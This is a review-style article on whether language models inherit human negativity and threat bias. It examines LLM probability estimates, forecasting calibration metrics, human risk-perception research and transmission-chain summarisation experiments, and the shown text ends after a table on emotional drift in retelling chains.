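# Do language models inherit human pessimism and threat bias in risk judgments and forecasts?

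## What counts as a skew toward alarm, and how it is measured

People now ask large language models for risk estimates and forecasts, such as how likely a patient is to have a certain disease or whether a ceasefire will hold until spring. Psychologists have found that people pay more attention to bad information than to equally strong good information, remember it better and give it more weight. They call this negativity bias, or threat bias when the information concerns possible danger. Language models learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing, so their probabilities may also lean toward alarming outcomes. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

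In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, 100 times how likely it was that a patient had pneumonia. The patient was a 35-year-old smoker, previously healthy, with five days of fatigue, a productive cough, worsening shortness of breath, a temperature of 38.9°C and weak breath sounds on the lower right side. The model's median estimate was 72%. The evidence supports a figure between 25% and 42%, according to *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), which drew that range from published research. The median estimate therefore overstated the risk of pneumonia by at least 30 percentage points.

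The 72% figure is weaker evidence of a skew toward alarm than it seems. For a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, GPT-4 put the chance of cardiac ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) at 3%, within the evidence range of 1% to 4%, so it did not overestimate the probability of every disease. More importantly, nobody asked it about an equally likely good outcome. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 72% came from a skew toward alarm or from one of several other errors.

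### From text to a number

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which can continue any passage. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for good results. A model could pick up a skew toward alarm at either stage.

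The simplest way to get a probability from the assistant is to ask for one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) prompted three models to act as forecasters on a prediction platform and "respond with ONLY a number between 0 and 1". The other common way is to skip the written answer and use the probabilities the network assigns to every possible next token. A researcher takes the values for "yes" and "no" and rescales them to add up to 1, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did with a small open model in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*.

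The probabilities that models write out are coarse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that models used fewer than 100 distinct values in its tests. The probabilities also vary from one run to the next, which is why Rodman and colleagues repeated the same prompt so often. Because of this coarseness and variation, a difference of a point or two on a single question means little.

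### Base rates and errors

Calling a probability too high requires a benchmark, such as the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a relevant set of cases. If 30 of 100 patients with the smoker's symptoms turn out to have pneumonia, the base rate is 30%. The rate depends on which set is chosen, since patients with a cough are a different group from patients with a cough, a fever and weak breath sounds. No one has to choose a set when the question states the rate. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) included 15 such questions in a test of 16 models, and every model repeated the stated rate, so any skew must arise where a model has to estimate the probability itself.

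Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance and about 20 of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at 20%. If 35 happen, the forecasts were too low.

Signed error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gives each of ten possible floods a 25% chance, and one happens. The error is +0.25 for each of the nine that did not happen and −0.75 for the one that did. The average is +0.15, so the model overestimated the chance of a flood by 15 percentage points.

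The Brier score squares each of those errors before averaging, and a lower score is better. The same ten forecasts score 0.1125. Forecasting the correct 10% for every flood would have scored 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 on any set of questions.

The Brier score squares each error, so it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. If a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to a set of events with base rate *r*, the score is *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². For events that happen 30% of the time, an alarmist who always answers 45% and a complacent forecaster who always answers 15% both score 0.2325, though their signed errors are +15 and −15 percentage points. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, also omits the direction, because it averages the sizes of the gaps between forecast and frequency. In Spiro's results from 568 resolved questions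 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same Brier score (0.183 and 0.182), while their signed errors were +0.118 and +0.140.

Signed error can hide large mistakes, because a model that is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half has an average error of zero. It therefore needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy such as the Brier score. Skill at ranking doesn't guarantee a good result on either measure, since a model may rank dangers correctly and still overestimate all of them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two models from 2026, gave the higher probability to the better-supported of two scientific hypotheses about three times in four. Their Brier scores were still not significantly better than those of a forecaster who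 always states the base rate.

Any finding about a model also depends partly on how researchers ask the question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.157 for Llama-3.3-70B when the model wrote out its probability, and 0.265 under a method called P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "true".

Scoring forecasts before every deadline has passed can also hide a skew toward alarm. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulates a perfect forecaster and finds that its forecasts look miscalibrated when scored this early. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether some disaster will happen by December, each with a true chance of 10%. By June perhaps five of the disasters have happened, and none of the others can yet count as a "no". If only the settled questions are scored in June, the 10% forecasts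 will look far too low, because the disaster happened in every case.

Some alarming estimates have no base rate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%. There are no past cases from which to compute the error of this estimate, so it cannot count as evidence of pessimism.

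### Four routes to the same high number

A skew toward alarm should mean pessimistic tilt, which is overestimating bad outcomes more than good outcomes that have the same base rate. An outcome's valence is whether it is good or bad for the people concerned. A model that estimates dangers accurately but underestimates good outcomes is also tilted.

Yes-bias is the tendency to assign too high a probability to whatever event a question names, good or bad. Asking about pneumonia, for example, can inflate the estimated probability of pneumonia. Cho and Koshiyama used complementary pairs, two questions about one case whose probabilities should add up to 100%, such as whether someone passes an exam and whether the same person fails it. GPT-5.4-mini assigned an average probability of about 57% to the good outcomes and about 56% to the bad ones. The figure for bad outcomes could be mistaken for pessimism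 if seen alone.

The term "negative bias" can be misleading here. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) use it to mean a model's tendency to answer "no" too often to yes-or-no questions. This is the opposite of a bias toward "yes" and has nothing to do with expecting bad events.

Compression toward 50% means stating probabilities closer to the middle than the evidence supports. It overestimates rare events and underestimates common ones, and since most disasters are rare, it looks like alarm. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes this error in a forecasting system built on OpenAI's model o3, which might give 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85. In one of two printed examples of the model's reasoning, it forecasts whether a corporate bond index will rise over a month. It starts at 62%, cites interest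 rates, thin summer trading and geopolitical headlines, and settles on 60%. Read alone, this looks slightly pessimistic. In the other example, on whether a swimming record will stand, the model lowers its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns, though the question involves no threat. Both adjustments move toward 50%, so the gloomy wording of the bond forecast does not show whether pessimism or compression caused the change.

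*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found something similar when it compared models with prediction markets. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave extreme probabilities, even where the market was nearly certain. But that comparison covers only outcomes that happened, so a general tendency to give low probabilities would produce the same pattern. Not all systems compress their forecasts toward 50%. Yuan and colleagues pushed a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts away from 50% with a fixed formula that turns 25% into 13% and 60% into 67%. If the forecasts had been compressed that much, the Brier score should have improved, but it got slightly worse, going from 0.152 to 0.154.

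Compression alone cannot explain the 72% for the smoker with the cough, because it can pull 30% up toward 50% but not past it.

The remaining possibility is deliberate caution. Where a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to act on a fairly low probability, but an assistant may report a high risk when it should report a modest risk that deserves action. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) separated caution from probability estimates by asking GPT-5.5 Thinking for both a percentage and a label. The model was given the records of patients who had survived a bleed around the brain. In the main sample of 201, 29.9% went on to develop delayed cerebral ischemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply. Among patients who did not develop it, the model chose the label "low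 risk" in about 31% of its assessments, compared with about 53% for two intensive care specialists. Its percentages were much less cautious. They were about right on average with first-day data and modestly too high with data up to the fifth day. Most of the caution therefore came from the model's strict threshold for "low risk", which it could apply without misjudging the probability.

### Separating tilt from yes-bias

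Simple arithmetic separates two of these errors. Let B be the signed error on bad events and G the signed error on good events with the same base rate. Yes-bias raises both by the same amount. Tilt raises the bad and lowers the good by the same amount. So B is yes-bias plus tilt, G is yes-bias minus tilt, and it follows that

yes-bias = (B + G) / 2

pessimistic tilt = (B − G) / 2

Suppose bad and good events each happen 10% of the time, and a model gives the bad ones a probability of 25% and the good ones 22%. Then B is 15 points and G is 12, so yes-bias is 13.5 points and tilt is 1.5. A study of only the bad events would show 15 points of apparent pessimism, ten times the actual tilt. If the model had instead given the good events 5%, B would still be 15 points, but G would be −5 and tilt would be 10.

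| Hypothetical model | Base rate (bad, good) | Forecast (bad, good) | B | G | Yes-bias | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes-bias | 10%, 10% | 25%, 22% | +15 | +12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Mostly tilt | 10%, 10% | 25%, 5% | +15 | −5 | 5 | 10 |
| Compression, equal base rates | 10%, 10% | 18%, 18% | +8 | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Compression, unequal base rates | 10%, 90% | 18%, 82% | +8 | −8 | 0 | 8 |

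The last two rows show why the base rates must match. Both describe one model, which moves every probability a fifth of the way toward 50%, whether the event is good or bad. It shows no tilt when tested on rare good events and rare bad ones, but 8 points of tilt and no yes-bias when tested on rare disasters and common good outcomes. All of that tilt comes from the choice of questions. Base rates are easy to mismatch because the bad events that people want forecast (wars, crashes, epidemics) tend to be rarer than the good ones that come to mind as a comparison.

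Even with matched events, if the base rates are equal and low, the yes-bias term includes compression. Adding events with a high base rate distinguishes the two, because yes-bias raises those forecasts too, while compression lowers them. Deliberate caution is harder to remove. If a model inflates the probability of dangers to be on the safe side but doesn't adjust its forecasts for good events, B rises, G does not, and the formula includes the difference in tilt. The remedy is to ask for the probability and the recommended response separately, as in the study by Ay and colleagues.

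### The two claims in "inherit"

The claim that language models inherit human pessimism means both that the models are skewed toward alarm and that the skew came from human text. Either part can be true without the other, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Spiro concludes that models took over human biases from their training data. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters on questions resolved before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. But that correlation rests on only five data points (p = 0.053), and for later questions it was −0.28. The errors could also be correlated without any inheritance, because both sets are measured against the same outcomes. If unusually few events happened in a subject area, models and people would both appear to overestimate. Spiro also did not sort the questions into good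 and bad events, so even if models did inherit a bias, it would be a tendency to overestimate events in general.

The 10% that models gave in Kauk's study plausibly has a human source, but nobody can check whether it is too high. AI researchers who answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo training data and choices made in post-training.

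An error that resembles a human one is weak evidence that a model is repeating what people write. The 553 practitioners whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed gave a median estimate of 80% for the smoker's chance of pneumonia, close to GPT-4's 72%. But GPT-4 did not share their error on another question in the survey, about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result is ill was 95%, while GPT-4's median matched the correct answer of about 2%.

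A better test of origin is to put the same questions to a base model and to its post-trained version. If only the post-trained version shows the skew, it did not come from the training text alone, though it may have come from the people who rated answers during post-training. Models can also inherit a skew only if humans have one. People pay more attention to bad news than to good, but they tend to expect too much good in their own lives, which psychologists call optimism bias. A model that copied human expectations faithfully could therefore err in either direction.

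## Human judgment: negativity, fear of vivid dangers, and optimism about oneself

Psychologists have studied negativity in what people notice, remember and believe, and in their numerical estimates of risk. Only these estimates can be compared directly with a model's forecasts. A person may be unable to stop reading about a shark attack and still know how rare such attacks are.

### Attention, memory and belief

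*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on topics from smells to marriages and concluded that bad events affect people more than good events of the same type. Studies of attention support this well. Pratto and John showed people personality words such as "sadistic" and "honest" in coloured ink and asked them to name the colour. People took longer when the word described a bad trait, apparently because its meaning distracted them. The delay occurred whether the list contained mostly good or mostly bad words, so the rarity of bad words can't explain it. In other experiments, 77% to 88% of people who were about to get good and bad news asked for the bad news first.

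The evidence from memory is less clear. In a follow-up by Pratto and John, people were twice as likely to remember the bad traits as the good ones. But people also tend to remember pleasant things about themselves, and the distress of bad memories fades faster than the pleasure of good ones. Baumeister and colleagues concede that memory offers only limited evidence for their thesis. Rozin and Royzman go further in a review from the same year, *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, and conclude that people remember good things better over longer periods. They cite a survey of more than 100 findings, most of which supported this conclusion.

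Rozin and Royzman are more confident about how people weigh good and bad things together. They point out that contact with a cockroach ruins a meal, but no food makes a plate of cockroaches edible. Similarly, if someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, but would still rather avoid the two together, the loss counts for more in combination than it does alone. These effects concern how people value outcomes and don't require any mistake about how likely the outcomes are.

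They are even compatible with cheerful expectations. Good events are much more common than bad ones, so it makes sense to expect something good while watching for danger. Rozin and Royzman take this argument from the psychologist Guido Peeters. *'Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things'*, a British Psychological Society interview with one of the 2001 review's authors, makes a similar point.

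Experiments on belief come closer to measuring judgments of probability. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, 2014) used ten facts, each worded in one version to stress a danger and in another to stress a benefit. Each of 202 American volunteers saw one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. The warnings averaged 4.74 and the benefits 4.34. A repeat with 977 people gave 4.59 and 4.16. Both versions rested on the same fact, so the warnings were not better supported. The gap is modest, about 7% of the length of the scale, and the volunteers rated how true a warning sounded without estimating how often the harm occurs.

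Fessler and colleagues explain the gap by how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who ignores a true warning about a poisonous plant may die, while someone who believes a false one only misses a meal. Manufacturers set smoke detectors to go off too easily for the same reason. People can deliberately act with caution without overestimating a danger, but here the caution affects the belief itself, so a person would exaggerate the danger as well as respond to it carefully.

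### Estimating how many people die of what

In the best-known study of how people estimate dangers, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, how many Americans died in a year from each of 41 causes. They told 40 of these people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000, which was roughly right, as a starting figure. The others started from 1,000 deaths by electrocution. The results below are for the first group, and average estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

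The group's estimates were too high for every cause that killed fewer than 700 people a year and too low for every cause that killed more than 900. The group estimated 379 deaths a year from botulism, which killed about 2 people, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed 738,000. This resembles the compression of probabilities toward 50%, except that these estimates were compressed toward the middle of the range of death tolls.

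Such an error can occur without fear. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare how common various occupations were, and how often various words appeared in print. People understated the difference between two causes of death when one was more than about 50 times as common as the other. They understated differences between occupations only when the true ratio was around 1,000 to 1, and they did not understate differences in word frequency. People may understate large differences more when they have less experience of the subject.

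The second error is in people's estimates for particular causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve of people's typical estimates for causes of each frequency, then looked for causes whose estimates were far above or below it.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ actual | Estimate ÷ curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 | 1.82 |
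| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

People estimated that homicide killed fewer than half as many Americans as it did. But their estimate was still twice the roughly 4,000 that the curve predicts for a cause of death that common. The popular claim that people overestimate murder holds in this study only relative to that prediction. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, but the estimate for tornadoes was more than five times the estimate for lightning.

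Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths by homicide as by suicide, although suicide killed more people. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. In a later experiment, people tried to correct earlier participants' estimates. Those who had read a warning about the influence of publicity and vivid memories did hardly better than those who had not.

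The effect of vividness has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data and two later studies of the same causes of death, one German and one Swiss. He sorted the causes into dramatic ones, such as tornadoes and homicide, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes, then compared each cause's rank in people's estimates with its rank in the official statistics. Ranks depend only on order, so they don't change when every estimate shrinks toward the middle.

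In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes more attention than their frequency justified. People overestimated those causes only in the American data. Across the three studies, the results were about seven times as likely if people judge dramatic and undramatic causes the same way as if they judge them differently. Pachur acknowledges that ranks may miss subtler distortions, but he found the same pattern in most of the other studies that collected such estimates.

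People's estimates did follow how many deaths of each kind they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur concludes that people may discount what they know only from the media. If so, a language model could pick up media distortions that people correct, because it has no acquaintances and learns about deaths only from text. It could also do better than people, because that text includes mortality statistics that few people have read.

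Neither error shows a pessimistic bias, because the study covered only causes of death, with no good outcomes for comparison.

### Why nuclear power seems riskier than its death toll

People may also call something very risky without expecting it to kill many people. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes this with the idea of dread risk. Hazards that people rate as uncontrollable also tend to be the ones they rate as catastrophic, deadly and frightening, and Slovic called this cluster of qualities dread. The more dread a hazard inspires, the riskier people rate it and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

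Nuclear power is the standard example. Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to judge thirty activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated nuclear power the riskiest, yet estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. They expected far more deaths in a disastrous year, but this explains only part of their ratings.

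A high risk rating therefore can't be scored as a high probability. A model that rates nuclear power 9 out of 10 for risk may reproduce a human reaction without any error in its estimate of how often people die. Detecting such an error would require a separate question about deaths or accidents.

### Optimism about oneself

Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants to judge what was likely "in general", not for themselves. When people judge their own futures, they usually seem to err toward optimism. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances about 15% higher than their classmates' for good events, such as owning a home, and about 20% lower for bad ones, such as divorce. If the students had judged correctly,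 their answers should have averaged out to no difference.

Tali Sharot and colleagues proposed an explanation in *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011). They asked people to estimate their chances of 80 misfortunes, told them how often each one happens to people like them, and then asked again. People revised their estimates more after better-than-expected news than after worse-than-expected news. Someone who does this repeatedly will end up too optimistic even with access to accurate statistics.

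Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that much of the apparent optimism could be a statistical artefact. Suppose a disease will strike 50 of 1,000 people, and everyone knows who those 50 are. A researcher asks all 1,000 to compare their risk with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 950 who will stay healthy answer −3, and the other 50 answer +3. The average is −2.7, which looks like strong optimism even though every answer is correct. The 50 have twenty times the average risk, but they can't report this on a scale that stops at +3. Small samples make the problem worse, because they often include too few of the people at high risk.

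If rarity makes people look optimistic about rare misfortunes, it should also make them look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people are right to say that they are less likely than average to win a large prize. Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus reported in 2004 that people thought they were less likely than others to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones, whether the events were good or bad. They attributed this to a real error, in which people think about their own chances and forget that the same reasons apply to everyone else. This error is not a preference for good outcomes, but researchers who ask only about rare misfortunes and common successes can't distinguish it from optimism, just as mismatched base rates can make a forecaster with compressed probabilities look pessimistic.

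In a 2013 reply, James Shepperd, Weinstein and colleagues argued that the objection applies only to group averages of people's comparisons with others, not to studies that check each person's prediction against that person's own result or measured risk. Studies of how people revise their estimates have faced a similar objection. Punit Shah, Harris and colleagues showed in 2016 that simulated agents who reason perfectly can produce the same lopsided revisions, and they found no optimism in five experiments. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests in which the bias remained.

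Harris and Hahn's argument makes Weinstein's 15% and 20% unreliable measures of how optimistic people are. The studies that check individual predictions are better evidence that some optimism is real, but it is mainly optimism about oneself. Someone can overestimate the national death toll from tornadoes and still feel sure that no tornado will hit their own house. It is therefore hard to say whether a model judging a stranger's case would copy the hopeful way people write about their own plans or the less hopeful way they write about other people's.

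### Experts and forecasters on catastrophe

People also disagree about the largest dangers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular catastrophic risks, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Both groups estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe by 2100, with a catastrophe defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

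The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave about 9% and 1%. The specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading others, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged.

Either group could be wrong. The experts know more about the dangers, but people who worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters have better records on ordinary questions, but those questions resolved within a few years, and none was about the end of humanity. There is no base rate from which to calculate either group's error, just as there is none for the 10% that models gave in Kauk's study.

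The tournament also included questions about the near future, partly to find out which group deserved more trust. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of them, and neither group was significantly more accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. But participants who did well on the short-run questions were about as worried about extinction as the rest, so the scores don't show which group was more accurate about catastrophe.

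A model trained on both groups' writing could give an estimate of 1% or 6%, and either would repeat informed human opinion. The tournament shows that a model's estimate of a catastrophe may depend on whose writing it reflects, but it doesn't show that experts are pessimists.

### What people write and what they read

Language models learn from text, so human biases matter here only as far as they affect what people write. Some kinds of writing dwell on harm. Fessler and colleagues collected 220 popular urban legends from the internet and asked seven students, who didn't know the hypothesis, whether each one described a danger or a benefit. They reported a danger in 78% of their judgments and a benefit in 24% (a story could contain both). In a sample of 219 supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world, the figures were 62% and 42%. Academic writing can also favor the negative. Baumeister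 and colleagues cite a count of more than 17,000 psychology articles in which 69% of the coverage went to negative subjects.

News publishers have a commercial reason to be negative, but the effect on clicks is small. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

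The result does not extend to threats. Words associated with fear lowered the number of clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction, while words associated with sadness raised it and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that negative articles get shared more, which gives journalists a reason to write more of them.

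Clicks also show what readers want, whereas a model learns from all its training text, whether or not anyone clicked on it. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%).

Human language tends to be positive. In *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias* (2015), Peter Dodds and colleagues asked native speakers of ten languages to rate how happy or sad common words made them feel. The ratings leaned toward happiness in all 24 collections of text they examined, including books, newspapers, song lyrics, film subtitles and tweets. Psychologists call the idea that people tend to use positive language the Pollyanna hypothesis. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites other research that found more positive than negative feeling on Twitter.

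However, counts of positive words are weak evidence about the probabilities a text conveys. The word "safe" counts as positive even in a warning that the water is not safe to drink. Likewise, a newspaper can describe a plane crash in terrible detail and correctly add that flying has never been safer. To learn a pessimistic bias from text, a model would have to infer how often events happen from the frequency or tone of reports, or learn from explicit estimates that are too pessimistic.

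"Human pessimism" is therefore several effects that point in different directions, and a model's errors would depend on which ones it copied. A model that copied the estimates in the 1978 study would overestimate deaths from botulism and underestimate deaths from heart disease. If it copied how people talk about their own plans, it would probably predict too few divorces.

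## Retelling and summarising: which content survives

The most direct evidence that language models have picked up a human preference for bad news comes from retelling experiments, which record what a model keeps when it shortens a text. They measure negativity bias and threat bias in the content it keeps, not in its estimates of how likely events are.

### How stories change as people pass them on

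Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Researchers divide the original story into small units, such as single events, and count how many of each kind remain after each retelling. A preference for one kind of content that is too slight to notice in one retelling can become obvious after several.

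Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, passed a story along 92 chains of four people each. The story follows a young woman on a flight abroad. Some events are good (the airline moves her to business class), some are bad (the man beside her has a nasty cold) and some are ambiguous (a young man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft). Bad events survived better than good ones, and people interpreted the ambiguous events negatively more often as the story moved along the chain. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, anxiety did not strengthen the effect.

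Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer separated threats from other bad news in *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018). Participants read about a product and chose which facts to tell a friend who wanted to buy it. Some facts described physical dangers, such as running shoes that can cause sprained ankles, and others described drawbacks, such as shoes that smell if nobody cleans them. People preferred to pass on the dangers. According to the abstract, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they did so even when the researchers presented the dangers as very unlikely. They also asked for further details about unlikely dangers 63% of the time, compared with 38% for other negative facts and 34% for likely benefits, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. People can therefore spread a warning without thinking that the harm is likely.

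### ChatGPT in the same experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used material from five human studies, including the two above, but replaced the human participants with ChatGPT (the 9 January 2023 version). For the story about Sarah, they asked ChatGPT to summarise the text, make it shorter and leave out information if necessary. They repeated the request twice, each time giving it the previous summary, and ran five of these three-step chains. One of the two researchers counted the events that survived, and a third person who did not know the predictions checked the count.

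In the product experiment, ChatGPT selected statements instead of summarising. Acerbi and Stubbersfield showed it a consumer report and eight statements about the product: two dangers, two drawbacks and four neutral facts. They asked it to pick the seven most important to tell a friend, then six of those seven, and so on until three remained. They ran five chains for each of three products (running shoes, a hair dye and an acne cream).

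| What ChatGPT favoured | Task | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad events over good ones | Summarising the story | 0.117 |
| Bad readings of ambiguous events over other readings | Summarising the story | 0.183 |
| Dangers over other statements | Choosing product facts | 0.523 |
| Drawbacks over neutral facts | Choosing product facts | 0.070 |

All four differences match the human results in direction. The story has eight good events and eight bad ones, so a difference of 0.117 is about one extra bad event per summary. Some of the bad events also matter more to the plot. For example, Sarah moves to business class because her seatbelt is broken, while the money she finds on the ground has no effect on later events. With a single story, it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT kept events because they were bad or because they mattered to the plot.

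The 52-point gap between dangers and neutral facts is about as large as the experiment allows, and it implies that ChatGPT kept both dangers at practically every step. The number of surviving statements falls from seven to three over the five steps, so five survive on average. If both dangers always survive, an average of three of the other six statements do, or 50%. The gap could exceed 50 points only because neutral facts survived slightly less often than drawbacks.

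That may simply have been good advice. ChatGPT was asked which facts the friend needed to make a good decision, and a buyer should hear that a hair dye can cause severe allergic reactions before hearing that it spreads easily. ChatGPT could give this warning first and still correctly estimate how rare these reactions are.

In another of the five experiments, ChatGPT favoured social information as well as bad news. It kept social information far more often than non-social information (a difference of 0.321), largely because it retained a story about a student's affair with her married professor. Acerbi and Stubbersfield note that this gossip was mostly negative, so the preferences for social and negative information may overlap.

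Most of the change happened in the first step, so the preference appears even in a single summary, which is what people usually ask for.

### Whether the preference came from human text

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute their results to the training data, arguing that a bias in a model "can only be a product of its training material". In their account, people notice, remember and share negative and threatening content, so more of it survives in the text they produce, and a model trained on that text favours the same content.

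The experiments can't confirm this, because nobody varied the training data or tested a base model. ChatGPT had gone through post-training, and the people who rated its answers may have preferred summaries that mention dangers. A model could also learn from balanced text that a useful product summary includes the warnings. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also didn't test other wordings of the request, though they thought it unlikely that their wording alone produced the results.

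Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. They found no clear difference in how positive the texts tended to become over repeated retelling, which suggests that post-training did not determine the tone of those two models' retellings. They think the developers may already have filtered the training data to suit human preferences. But they scored the tone of each text as a whole, which can't show whether bad events survived better than good ones.

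### Newer models and longer chains

Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected the preference to persist in later models, because developers would have little reason to consider it harmful. Later studies have mostly used other texts and measured tone, with mixed results.

Perez and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six post-trained models, including GPT-4o-mini, starting from 20 human-written texts. When the models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, the texts mostly kept their positive or negative tone. When the models could take inspiration from the text or continue it, the tone tended to become more positive. Rude and disrespectful language quickly disappeared, and the results don't suggest a steady drift toward bad news.

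Single summaries often soften the original too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared news interviews with summaries by four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 13.1% of the summaries turned a negative text neutral, while 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral text negative. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that openly available models summarised people's life stories more positively than those people had experienced them.

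News summaries by web browsers with built-in AI show a similar pattern. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that, depending on the topic, summaries reduced anger in 51% to 63% of cases and negativity in 25% to 55%. But some summaries made the news sound worse. The researchers examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did, and 159 neutral articles whose three summaries were all more negative. These summaries condensed the criticism and doubt and dropped most of the context that softened it, rather than inventing facts. Because the researchers picked these articles for their gloomier summaries, the examples show how a summary can become alarming but not how often this happens.

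Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied much longer chains. They passed texts through Gemini 3.0 Flash 100 times, each time asking it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One experiment used five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. After the last step, they asked the model to share the message with a human reader. They ran 100 chains for each version, and a language model judged which emotion was strongest.

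| Emotion in the original post | Still strongest after 100 retellings | Still strongest after rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

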